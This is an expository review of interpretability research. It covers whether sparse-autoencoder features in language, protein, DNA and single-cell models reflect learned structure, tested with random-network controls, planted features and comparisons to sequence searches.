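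Researchers can also use word matching to narrow down a search before running a method that needs more compute. Anders and colleagues ranked texts by influence and by word matching, then tested how well each ranking separated the other's top 100 texts from random ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Influence scored 0.83 on the top word matches, while word matching scored only 0.63 on the most influential texts. Most texts that a word search finds are therefore worth checking for influence, but the search will miss many influential texts that use different words.

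Most networks compute continuous functions, so they must treat inputs similarly when the inputs are close enough together. In the animal network, the activations for two pictures differ by at most about 10 times the distance between the pictures, so pictures 0.01 apart have activations within about 0.1 of each other. In a deep network this multiplier can be very large, which is why an attacker can often change a classifier's answer by altering a photograph too slightly for people to notice.

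## Do discovered concepts come from the network or from the data?

Random networks preserve some of the similarity between their inputs, so two of them can seem similar without having learned anything. Discovered concepts raise the same problem. If a sparse autoencoder finds a feature for the word "small", the network may have learned something about size, or the feature may exist only because "small" is a common word. The examples that activate the feature most could look the same in both cases.

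Researchers can test whether concepts come from the network or the data with a null model, a comparison case in which a sound method should find nothing learned. Adebayo and colleagues did this for heatmaps by randomising a network's weights. In a well-known example from brain science, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. Parts of its brain seemed to respond until the researchers corrected for the thousands of measurements in each scan. The title of an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, goes on to compare news about sparse autoencoders to that salmon.

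### Why a random network can have readable features

A network with random weights still receives structured inputs. The toy dictionary built each picture from the horse on the beach, (1, 1, 0), by adding (8, 8, 0) for grass and (0, 0, 1) for a cow. Suppose a layer with arbitrary weights computes x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ and 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃. It turns the three vectors into (−1, 3), (−8, 24) and (3, −1), and the cow on grass becomes

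(−1, 3) + (−8, 24) + (3, −1) = (−6, 26)

Two vectors still describe all four pictures, so a dictionary for this layer can have entries for "grass" and "cow" even though the layer has learned nothing about either.

The same holds for any weight matrix. If the inputs are sparse combinations of dictionary vectors, x = Dz, then the layer's outputs are Wx = (WD)z, with the same sparse strengths z and a new dictionary WD. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to explain why autoencoders might find readable features in language models with random weights. The paper also shows that small random networks with ReLUs can make inputs look sparser than they were, so some of the structure may come from the network's design. It leaves open which explanation matters more.

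### Trained and random language models

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the model's input
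- the model as it was before training
- a control that kept the trained weights but replaced the embedding with new random noise every time a token appeared

In the control, the word "small" never looks the same twice, so there should be almost nothing for a feature to respond to consistently.

They scored the features mainly by "fuzzing", an automated test of whether a written explanation fits a feature:

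1. A language model reads passages that activate the feature and writes an explanation.
2. The test marks certain tokens in further passages. In some passages these are the tokens that activate the feature, and in others they are not.
3. A language model reads the explanation and judges which passages have the right tokens marked.
4. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

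In Pythia-6.9B, the explanation scores for the trained and random versions largely overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the two versions. The pattern held in smaller checks with ten times as much training data and with other dictionary sizes. The explanation scores also failed to distinguish a plainly bad autoencoder on Pythia-1B, which had a very small dictionary and only four active features per token. It reconstructed the activations much less well, but its explanations scored about the same.

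One feature from layer 20 of a random model shows how this can happen. It responded to the text "Stark" regardless of what it referred to, including in the names of a town, a lighting company and the comic-book character Tony Stark. The automatic explanation instead described the feature as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. According to a reply in the online discussion, several interpretability researchers accepted the results as valid but thought the explanation pipeline was partly responsible for them.

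### How widely a feature's activity spreads

Heap and colleagues found a measure that did separate trained models from random ones. For each feature, they added up its activation on each distinct token in its top examples. If pₜ is the share of the total that falls on token t, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to "doctor", "nurse", "clinic" and "surgery" has an entropy of 2 bits.

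In the trained models, entropy increased with depth, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, entropy tended to be low and did not rise in this way. Even in the deepest layers of a random model, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

The control's features had the highest entropy of all but responded to no recognisable pattern, so high entropy does not guarantee an abstract concept. Combining entropy with the explanation score is more informative. In random models, features that responded to more tokens tended to have explanations that fit worse. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their explanations. Averaging the score over all features hides this group, because single-word features score well in both kinds of model.

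Entropy can also underestimate how abstract a feature is. A feature that responds to "bank" only when it means the side of a river would have an entropy of 0, even though it depends on the context. Heap and colleagues present entropy as a preliminary indicator of abstractness, not a direct measure.

### When the scores do separate them

The gap between trained and random models was larger in small models, where the random versions scored relatively poorly. This agrees with Anthropic's earlier finding, from 2023, that explanation scores clearly separated trained single-layer models from random ones.

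Board games are another exception. In a 2024 study of models trained on records of chess games, sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in the trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because many concepts have their own rare words, so a feature for the token "serendipitous" looks like a feature for a concept. A knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on the position of several pieces, so it can't be identified from any single move in the record. On this account, random networks should do worst where concepts are least visible in the input. The next section describes studies of protein models that use the same control.

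### Planting features to see whether an autoencoder finds them

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from features they had chosen. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations, each with exactly 3,200 dictionary entries and a target of 20 active at a time. They counted one of the chosen features as found if some entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

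When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, limits the number of active features across a batch of inputs, and it found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth kind, TopK, applies the limit to each input separately and found 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter limit makes training less likely to settle on a different dictionary.

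Features in real text differ greatly in how often they occur. In a second experiment, the rarest planted features occurred about once in 300,000 activations and the most common about once in 16. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. A rare feature contributes so little to the total error that an autoencoder can leave it out with almost no increase in error.

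The features in these experiments occurred independently, unlike real features. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on a published benchmark with correlated features. TopK again came closest, with an average similarity to the true features of 0.64 or 0.83 depending on how many could be active, compared with 0.31 to 0.50 for the others. These results show that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still be wrong, but not that dictionaries for real models are equally wrong, because real activations may not be built from planted directions.

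### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also devised null models for the autoencoder itself. They trained three restricted versions on activations from Gemma-2-2B:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
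- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine the pattern of inputs that each feature responds to, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

In the main comparison, the restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. On probing, which tests how well the single best feature predicts a labelled concept, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. On editing, which tests whether changing features can alter one fact without altering others, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

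These scores come from different restricted versions. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK autoencoders at the middle layer of Gemma, using the better of two random starting schemes for each version.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, best feature | Probing, best five | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
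| frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matches the fully trained autoencoder throughout. Across all the models, layers and versions that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing with the best feature, and 20 of 30 for editing. The gaps are small, though, considering that a central part of each restricted version is random.

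The editing scores at the other two layers tested are hard to interpret. The score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the others stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would fail the first part and pass the second, for a score of about 0.5. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones. Since no version did well, we can't conclude from these scores that random directions are as good as learned ones.

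The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, a random starting vector r typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with a given concept direction y. The vector 0.8r + 0.6y satisfies the restriction but has a similarity of about 0.6 with y. The encoder is also free to learn, and it controls when a feature is active, which affects the interpretability score. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

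A tighter restriction partly answers this objection. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, a direction can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a concept. Variance explained fell to 0.69 and probing to 0.64, but editing was still 0.68. TopK had done very well on planted features, but on real activations its restricted versions also scored only slightly below the trained one.

### Finding a good feature by searching many

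Random features do well at probing partly because there are so many candidates. The Gemma dictionaries had 73,728 features, and the test picks the ones that best separate examples of a concept from counterexamples. If 30,000 features had no relation to a concept, a test with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 300 of them.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) adapts a statistical method called knockoffs to this problem. Each feature gets an artificial double that has similar correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the labels. A classifier receives both, and a feature counts as a discovery only if the classifier relies on it sufficiently more than on its double. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features from one layer of Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The method selected 129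 features, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries (about 13).

Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but the test supports only a narrower claim, because a good feature can fail it. A feature for French place names, for example, should fail a test about whether a review is positive. The doubles also assume bell-shaped activations, but a sparse feature's activation is usually 0. The result comes from one small model and one run.

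### Inadequate scores or meaningless features

These tests show that common scores are inadequate, because a high explanation score, good reconstruction or a successful probe can occur even when the network, or an essential part of the autoencoder, is random. They don't show that features from trained models are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both reject that reading of their results. A score that is similar for trained and random components can't establish whether the features are meaningful.

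The two null models also test different things. Randomising the network tests whether a feature depends on what the network learned, while randomising the autoencoder leaves the network fully trained and tests whether the feature depends on what the autoencoder learned. An autoencoder with random directions could still pick up genuine information from the trained network, so its success is weak evidence that the concepts come from the data alone. The results with random networks are more relevant to the Apollo researchers' argument that activations contain structure the network never uses.

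Better measures can pass such tests. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) used image models to compare trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. One existing score, based on how similar a feature's top images are, barely differed between them. Another, which measures how well the features preserve each image's nearest neighbours, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. A third failed on photographs of birds but not of everyday scenes.

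Their own method uses labels that people have attached to the pictures. For each label, such as "spotted breast", it finds up to three features that together are active on the right pictures. It then tests those features on pairs of pictures that differ in one property. An image generator might, for instance, change a bird's breast from plain to spotted and leave the rest alone. The score is

Δ_add − Δ_rem

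where Δ_add is the average change in the features for the property added, and Δ_rem the average change in those for the property removed. If the "spotted" features switch on in 60% of pairs and the "plain" features switch off in 50%, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1. It fell to nearly 0 for the untrained autoencoder and for random activations.

As TopK dictionaries grew, their features matched the bird labels better, but after an early peak they responded less reliably to edits to the pictures. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain features that match labels by coincidence, and the matches of untrained autoencoders also improved with size. Both the matching score and the edits require labels, so they can't assess concepts that nobody has named.

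Even a feature that responds correctly to edited inputs may have no effect on the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that statistics on natural inputs do not in general determine the effect of changing a feature. Suppose a layer has two values, a and b, and b is 0 for every natural input. One network outputs a and another outputs a + 5b. Their outputs are the same on all natural inputs, but raising b by 1 doesn't change the first network's output and raises the second's by 5.

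In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical method had ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, a gradient calculation through the network correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output's score in 91% to 97% of cases where there was an effect. A linear fit to the activations was right in only 17% to 35%. This is strong evidence that discovery scores are poor guides to the effects of intervening on features, and that some of the features do affect what the network does.

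### The choice of probe dataset

Even when a feature depends on the network's weights, its name can depend on the probe dataset. The name is based on the examples in that dataset that activate the feature most strongly, so a different dataset might suggest a different name.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues described this problem in 2021 in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of a widely used language model from Google. They looked at the sentences that most activated a given neuron in several collections of text. Within one collection, these sentences often shared an obvious theme, but the theme could be different in another collection. The same happened with directions that combined several neurons. They attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of English in each collection, since the top sentences from a collection of questions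 are very different from those in a collection of novels.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar effect for concepts that people name in advance. Different labelled image collections gave very different explanations of the same image model. Many of the concepts were also harder for a model to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. If a network can recognise a bedroom more easily than a pillow, it is doubtful that detecting a pillow explains how it recognises the bedroom.

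Both studies predate the widespread use of sparse autoencoders, but these autoencoders have the same problem because they depend on data in two ways. The training text determines which features are common enough to get a dictionary entry, as the experiments with planted features show, and the probe dataset determines which examples people see. Comparing a feature's top examples from several datasets is an easy way to check its name.

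### Features for words instead of meanings

Features that activate on single words turn up in trained models too. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for "The" at the start of a sentence. The autoencoder may be missing other concepts that the language model represents. Bhalla and colleagues think this is more likely than the model representing little beyond such patterns. If they are right, the method is a third source of discovered concepts, besides the network and the data.

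In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the training objective. An ordinary autoencoder adds up the error and the sparsity penalty for each token separately, so shuffling the tokens of a story would leave the total unchanged. This amounts to assuming that concepts at different positions are independent. But Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation, and that activations later in a text needed more dimensions to describe. An autoencoder with the same limit on active features at every position cannot allow for this increase.

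When they clustered the feature strengths for the tokens of a story, the groups mostly followed word identity, with occurrences of "and" together regardless of what was happening. Their alternative, temporal feature analysis, splits each activation into two parts:

xₜ = xₚ,ₜ + xₙ,ₜ

The method splits the activation at position t into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new, and only the new part has to be sparse. The predictable parts clustered by event in the story. In a test on 50 artificial stories with clear breaks between events, the predictable parts of two tokens were much more alike when both tokens came from the same event. Ordinary features showed little similarity whether or not the tokens shared an event.

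Lubana and colleagues also separated the slowly changing part of Gemma-2-2B's activations from the quickly changing part. On the CKA scale, where 1 is a perfect match, ordinary autoencoders scored between 0.35 and 0.37 with the slow part and 0.54 with the fast part. The predictable part of their method scored 0.75 with the slow part. The method's overall reconstruction error was about the same as that of the best ordinary autoencoders, so comparing errors alone would not have shown what those autoencoders were missing.

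Bhalla and colleagues keep the ordinary autoencoder design but reserve 20% of the features for slowly changing content. They add a reward when these features are similar on neighbouring tokens and different on tokens from other texts. Without the second condition, a feature that never changed would be rewarded. On exam questions, the reserved features grouped tokens by question and subject, while the remaining features grouped them by part of speech. Simple classifiers also predicted the subject much more accurately from these autoencoders' features than from ordinary ones, with little or no loss of accuracy on parts of speech.

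However, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) points out that features for concepts often become active at scattered positions, so neighbouring tokens may be the wrong place to look for them. It instead trains sparse autoencoders on the average activation over a whole stretch of text. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) carries part of each feature's activity forward from one token to the next.

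In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also average over passages, here 32 to 512 tokens long. One version reconstructs the passage's own average, and another predicts the average of a neighbouring passage from the same document. They trained both on Qwen3.5-9B-Base and examined 1,000 random features from each. They counted a feature as high-level if at least six of its ten strongest passages shared a concept that no simple rule about wording could explain. In the version that reconstructs the passage's own average, 34.8% of features were high-level, compared with 17.2% in an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder.

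Wang and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders could detect backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. The word "wait" often marks backtracking, but it has other uses, such as asking a visitor to wait by the entrance. After they removed such cue words, the version that reconstructs its own passage still detected 66% of cases, while the two autoencoders that work on single tokens detected under 5%. The information was evidently present in the activations, but the usual single-token autoencoders did not make it accessible.

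The version of the autoencoder that predicts a neighbouring passage did best at matching passages from the same document that had few words in common. The right passage was among its top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best single-token method. Because this autoencoder trains on neighbouring passages, it could learn from the text itself that a passage about lava belongs with one about eruptions, even on top of a network with random weights. The result therefore doesn't show that the connection comes from the language model.

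## Proteins, genomes and molecules

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string in a 20-letter alphabet. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Proteins are useful for comparing similarity in sequence with similarity in shape or function, because laboratories can measure shape and function separately from the sequence. Biologists have also spent decades labelling the parts of proteins, so researchers can check the concepts they find in a network against existing databases.

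### Counting matching letters

Biologists usually compare two proteins by sequence identity, the share of aligned positions at which the letters match. MKTAYIAKQR and MKSAYLAKQR match at eight of ten positions, so their identity is 80%. A program first aligns the sequences, adding gaps where necessary, because one extra letter near the start would otherwise misalign all the later letters. To learn about a new protein, biologists search a database for similar sequences with a program such as BLASTp and assume that the closest matches have a similar fold and function.

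This works because matching letters are usually evidence of common descent. Natural selection removes most changes that would ruin the fold, so related proteins tend to keep the same fold. In 1999 Burkhard Rost analysed more than a million alignments between proteins of known structure. Above roughly 30% identity, 90% of the pairs were related, but below 25% identity, fewer than 10% were.

Many related proteins fall below that threshold. Myoglobin stores oxygen in the muscles of whales, and leghaemoglobin binds oxygen in the roots of lupins. They match at only about 15% of positions, yet both fold into the same arrangement of helices around an iron-containing group. Given enough time, evolution can replace most of a protein's amino acids while preserving its shape.

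Proteins with nearly identical sequences can also have different folds. In *A minimal sequence code for switching protein structure and function*, Alexander and colleagues (2009) started with two natural protein segments, one folded into a bundle of three helices and the other into a four-stranded sheet with one helix. They changed letters in both until the two 56-letter sequences differed at a single position, where one had leucine and the other tyrosine. The sequences were 98% identical but still had different folds. The usual reason for trusting sequence identity, common ancestry, did not apply because the researchers had engineered the matches.

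### Activity cliffs

Chemists use a similar rule when they look for drugs. They list the small fragments in each molecule, then divide the number that two molecules share by the number found in at least one of them. If two molecules have 40 fragments each and share 38, their similarity is 38/42 ≈ 0.90. Molecules this similar usually have similar effects.

An activity cliff is a pair of very similar molecules with very different potency. An added methyl group, a carbon atom with three hydrogens, can fill a gap in the pocket where a drug binds to a protein, or it can collide with the pocket's wall. Comparing the two molecules alone can't show which will happen, because the pocket is part of the protein.

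If one molecule works at a concentration of 1 nanomolar and a nearly identical one works only at 1,000, their potencies are 9 and 6 on the logarithmic scale that chemists use. A model that predicts the same value for both minimises its squared error by predicting 7.5, which puts the concentration off by a factor of about 32 for each molecule. To do better, the model's output has to change steeply between the two inputs, and the model needs training examples that show where this change occurs.

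Van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, tested 24 methods on molecules that act on 30 biological targets. All the methods were less accurate on activity cliffs, which are pairs of molecules with similar structures but very different potency. Deep networks did worse than simpler models that used properties chosen by chemists, so a network that learns its own representation won't necessarily separate similar inputs.

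Changing one amino acid can disable an enzyme. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* found that a network's features can help identify such changes. When a change pushed an annotated feature below its normal activity at more positions, the protein had lost more function in laboratory tests. The method did not train on those test results.

### Matching features to a database

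ESM-2 is a protein language model, trained to fill in missing letters in protein sequences. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on the six layers of a small version with 8 million parameters. Each layer has 320 neurons, and each autoencoder had more than 10,000 features. To find out what the features stood for, they compared them with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of protein annotations:

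1. Decide at which letters of each protein the feature counts as active.
2. Calculate the precision P, the share of those letters that have the annotation.
3. Calculate the recall R, the share of annotated regions in which the feature is active.
4. Combine them as F1 = 2PR/(P + R), and count a match if F1 is above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

Counting regions in step 3 makes a large difference. One feature was active on just two letters in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of letters long. It was never active elsewhere in the test proteins, so its precision was 1. Its recall was 0.011 and its F1 score about 0.02 when counted by letter, but both were 1 when counted by region. Counting by region is a reasonable way to credit a feature that is more specific than its label, but it also makes matches easier to get. *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues,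 2026) used two ways of scoring features from Boltz-2, a model that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. At one layer, 53% of concepts had a matching feature when recall was measured over whole complexes, and 29% when it was measured position by position.

With their method, Simon and Zou found up to 2,548 matching features per layer, covering up to 143 concepts. Individual neurons gave at most 46 matches, covering at most 15 concepts. When they shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained new autoencoders, no features matched the Swiss-Prot concepts, but hundreds still matched single amino acids, much like the feature for "Stark" in a random language model. The loss of features for binding sites and domains after shuffling is strong evidence that those features depend on what ESM-2 learned.

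A label that matches a feature may still describe it wrongly. Simon and Zou found three features that matched one type of barrel-shaped protein in bacterial membranes. One was specific to that type, with an F1 score of 0.998. The other two, with scores of 0.793 and 0.611, responded to barrel-shaped proteins in general.

InterProt is a similar project on ESM-2. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) concluded that the model represents a protein through both generic features and features specific to one protein family.

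The largest effort so far concerns ESMC, a newer model with up to 6 billion parameters from the research organisation Biohub. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* describes a dictionary of 16,384 features at layer 60, of which 64 are active at each amino acid. Biohub also trained dictionaries of 8,192 to 131,072 features. As with the golden retriever feature, a larger dictionary may split one feature for all metal-binding sites into separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops.

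AI agents wrote a description of every feature in this dictionary. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the categories, which include structural motifs (3,096 features), ligand-binding sites (2,984), domains (2,254) and catalytic function (1,189). Having a description is a much weaker standard than passing a test such as Simon and Zou's, because a language model can write a plausible description of almost anything.

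Biohub uses these features to organise 6.8 billion proteins in its ESM Atlas, and presents this as an alternative to grouping by sequence or existing labels. Organising them by feature requires choosing how much each feature counts. One of Biohub's options divides a feature's strength by its maximum and multiplies the result by log(N/f), where N is the number of proteins and f is the number in which the feature is active. The multiplier is 6.9 for a feature found in one protein in 1,000, and 0.7 for one found in half of them. Two proteins therefore count as alike mainly if they share rare features.

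### Dictionaries from a model that learned to fold

In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) examined how a dictionary changes when a model learns to predict protein structures. RumiFold combines ESMC with Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model. ESMC turns each amino acid into a vector, Qwen processes the whole protein twice, and a linear layer predicts the three-dimensional structure from the result. During the second pass, Qwen stores vectors for each amino acid, and Lu and colleagues call these vectors the protein's memory. Qwen's attention layers look them up when someone asks a question about the protein.

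They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the memory and on the ESMC vectors that RumiFold receives, then compared the features with several thousand Swiss-Prot concepts. They labeled a feature only if it predicted a concept on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did. The last three columns show how many concepts of each kind had a dedicated feature.

| Source of the dictionary | Features with a label | Domains and motifs (of 179) | Binding sites (of 141) | Active sites (of 69) |
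|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMC input | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| RumiFold, before final training on function | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 |
| RumiFold, after final training on function | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| untrained dictionary | 1.1% | – | – | – |

The gap between 13.7% and 1.1% is less impressive than it looks. The labelling rule already sets its threshold with an untrained dictionary, so the 1.1% is close to a false positive rate, and up to a twelfth of the labels on the trained dictionary may be coincidences. The control also leaves the network trained, whereas Simon and Zou shuffled the weights, so it doesn't test whether the labels depend on what the network learned.

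The ESMC input had the most labelled features, but most of them detect protein families. The memory had fewer labels overall but covered more of the places where proteins do their chemistry. A high percentage of labelled features can therefore come with narrow coverage, because many features may match similar concepts.

Lu and colleagues attribute the additional site features to training on folding, since most were present before the final training on function. But the model had already gone through an earlier stage of function training, in which it learned to list a protein's functional residues, and that stage may have produced some of the new features. Training an autoencoder on a version of the model trained on folding but not yet on function would separate the two effects.

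Other tests did use such a version. In the ESMC vectors, 37% of a protein's ten nearest neighbours had the same broad function. After training on folding alone, 54% did, so learning structure brought proteins with similar functions closer together. Simple classifiers found active sites more accurately from the folding model's activations than from ESMC's on two of the three test sets, but less accurately on the third, which tested unfamiliar protein families.

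Lu and colleagues also tested whether RumiFold's answers depend on these sites. In 1,448 enzymes that the model had correctly described as catalytic, they replaced the catalytic amino acids and their immediate neighbours with alanine, a small, unreactive amino acid. The model changed its answer for 32% of the enzymes, compared with 3% when they replaced the same number of amino acids elsewhere. Restoring the original memory at the catalytic sites, while leaving the altered sequence in place, recovered 90% of the lost answers, whereas restoring it elsewhere recovered 3%. The model evidently uses information stored at those sites, although they did not switch individual features on or off.

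Smaller changes had much less effect. Among 699 single-letter changes known to reduce or abolish a protein's activity, 12% changed the model's answer, compared with 7% of 475 changes known to be harmless. RumiFold has features for active sites, but it still gives the same answer for most pairs of near-identical proteins, even when only one of them works.

### What a sequence search would also find

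Members of a protein family usually have similar sequences, so a sequence search such as BLASTp should find most of the proteins that a family-detecting feature responds to. This applies to many features in these dictionaries, since most of RumiFold's labelled features detect families or domains, and MIT News reports that another group's autoencoders most often found features for protein families and certain functions.

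Hu and colleagues compared ESMC's features with BLASTp on 4,868 enzymes from microbes, divided into 161 classes by the reaction they speed up. BLASTp predicted the class of a test enzyme from its matches in the training set. The feature-based method trained a linear classifier on either the 64 most active features in each protein or those 64 plus the strengths of all the features. A third method used the three-letter strings in each sequence.

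| Method | First guess correct | Correct class in top five |
|---|---|---|
| three-letter strings | 57.3% | 68.8% |
| BLASTp | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| 64 most active features | 78.9% | 88.5% |
| active features and strengths | 85.6% | 90.5% |

BLASTp found no match for 12.6% of the test enzymes, and these counted as errors. When it found a match, its top prediction was right about 92% of the time. So the features are most useful for proteins without a recognisable relative. Hu and colleagues report that, for those proteins, the 64 most active features put the right class in the top five 62% of the time.

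These figures need some caution. The paper also reports a top-five accuracy of only 65.6% for the same features on the 61% of test proteins least similar to the training set. Even a perfect score on the other 39% would give 79% overall, not 88.5%.

A test of RumiFold had a similar result. The model answered questions about proteins, and Lu and colleagues scored how closely its wording matched the reference answers. Copying the answer for the nearest training protein scored 67.3, slightly better than RumiFold's 66.2. RumiFold had a small advantage only for proteins less than 30% identical to anything in the training set, where sequence identity is no longer a reliable guide. It scored 45.9 on those proteins, and copying scored 42.5.

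Sequence identity may also help show which training examples shaped a protein model. In *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design*, Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025) describe an analysis with influence functions in which related proteins were the most influential training examples. They suggest that if this also holds for models that generate proteins, an ordinary sequence search could find the most influential examples. Word matching works less well for language models, because influential texts often share few words with the answer.

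Features for particular sites are the most likely to detect something a sequence search would miss. RumiFold has features for histidines that bind ubiquinone (F1 score 0.96), cysteines that bond with each other (0.75) and cysteines that hold iron–sulfur clusters (0.64). Unrelated proteins can have such sites. For example, the digestive enzyme chymotrypsin and the bacterial enzyme subtilisin independently evolved the same three catalytic amino acids. Their folds are different, and the three amino acids come in a different order along the chain, so BLASTp would not link the two enzymes. Other site features are less remarkable, such as RumiFold's feature for the KMSKS motif, which a search for those five letters would largely find.

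None of these studies measured how many features a search would miss. One way to measure this would be to take the proteins that activate a feature most strongly, keep only one from each group that BLASTp can link, and check whether the remaining proteins still share the feature's label.

### Letters and binding motifs in DNA

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on HyenaDNA, a small model trained on the human genome. Some features responded to just one of DNA's four nucleotides, such as cytosine. Others matched binding motifs, short patterns where proteins called transcription factors attach to DNA and switch genes on or off. These features were usually right when active, but many missed a large share of the sites.

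The nucleotide features are weak evidence that HyenaDNA learned anything, since Simon and Zou found features for single amino acids even after shuffling a protein model's weights. Guan and colleagues did not report a similar control. The motif features are more interesting, but their labels came from JASPAR, a database that predicts binding sites by scanning DNA for known letter patterns. A pattern search would therefore find the same sites. A match with these labels shows that the feature responds to the pattern, but it doesn't show that a transcription factor binds there in a living cell.

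*GENOME-FACTORY* (2026) presents a software library that includes a sparse autoencoder for genomic models, which it describes as a first step rather than a validated method for biological discovery.

### Genes that vary together

Single-cell models learn from measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells. They could learn which genes regulate others, or only which genes tend to be active together. For instance, the genes for copying DNA and those for separating chromosomes are both active in dividing cells. A model can use the activity of one group to predict that of the other, even if neither group controls the other.

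Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, examined two such models, Geneformer and scGPT. For each feature, he took the 20 genes that activated it most and checked whether they were unusually common in any gene group from five databases. This was true of 52% of the 82,525 features from Geneformer and 31% of the 24,527 from scGPT. Genes that work in the same process tend to vary together, so these matches can't distinguish regulation from co-variation.

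Removing a feature from Geneformer usually affected the model's output for the feature's annotated genes more than for other genes, with a median ratio of 2.36 across 50 features. This is evidence that the model uses the features, but a model that predicts genes from the genes that usually appear with them would behave the same way.

If a model represents gene regulation, suppressing a transcription factor should change the features for the genes that factor controls in particular. Kendiukhov tested this in Geneformer with data from leukaemia cells in which researchers had suppressed one gene at a time. The model's features usually responded to the suppression but rarely reflected which genes a transcription factor controls. At least one feature changed for 92 of 100 suppressed genes, but the changed features matched the factor's known targets for only 3 of 48 transcription factors.

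The autoencoder had trained only on leukaemia cells, so Kendiukhov trained another on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells. The number of transcription factors with a specific response rose from three to five. But none of the original three was among the five, which suggests that some or all of these successes were due to chance.

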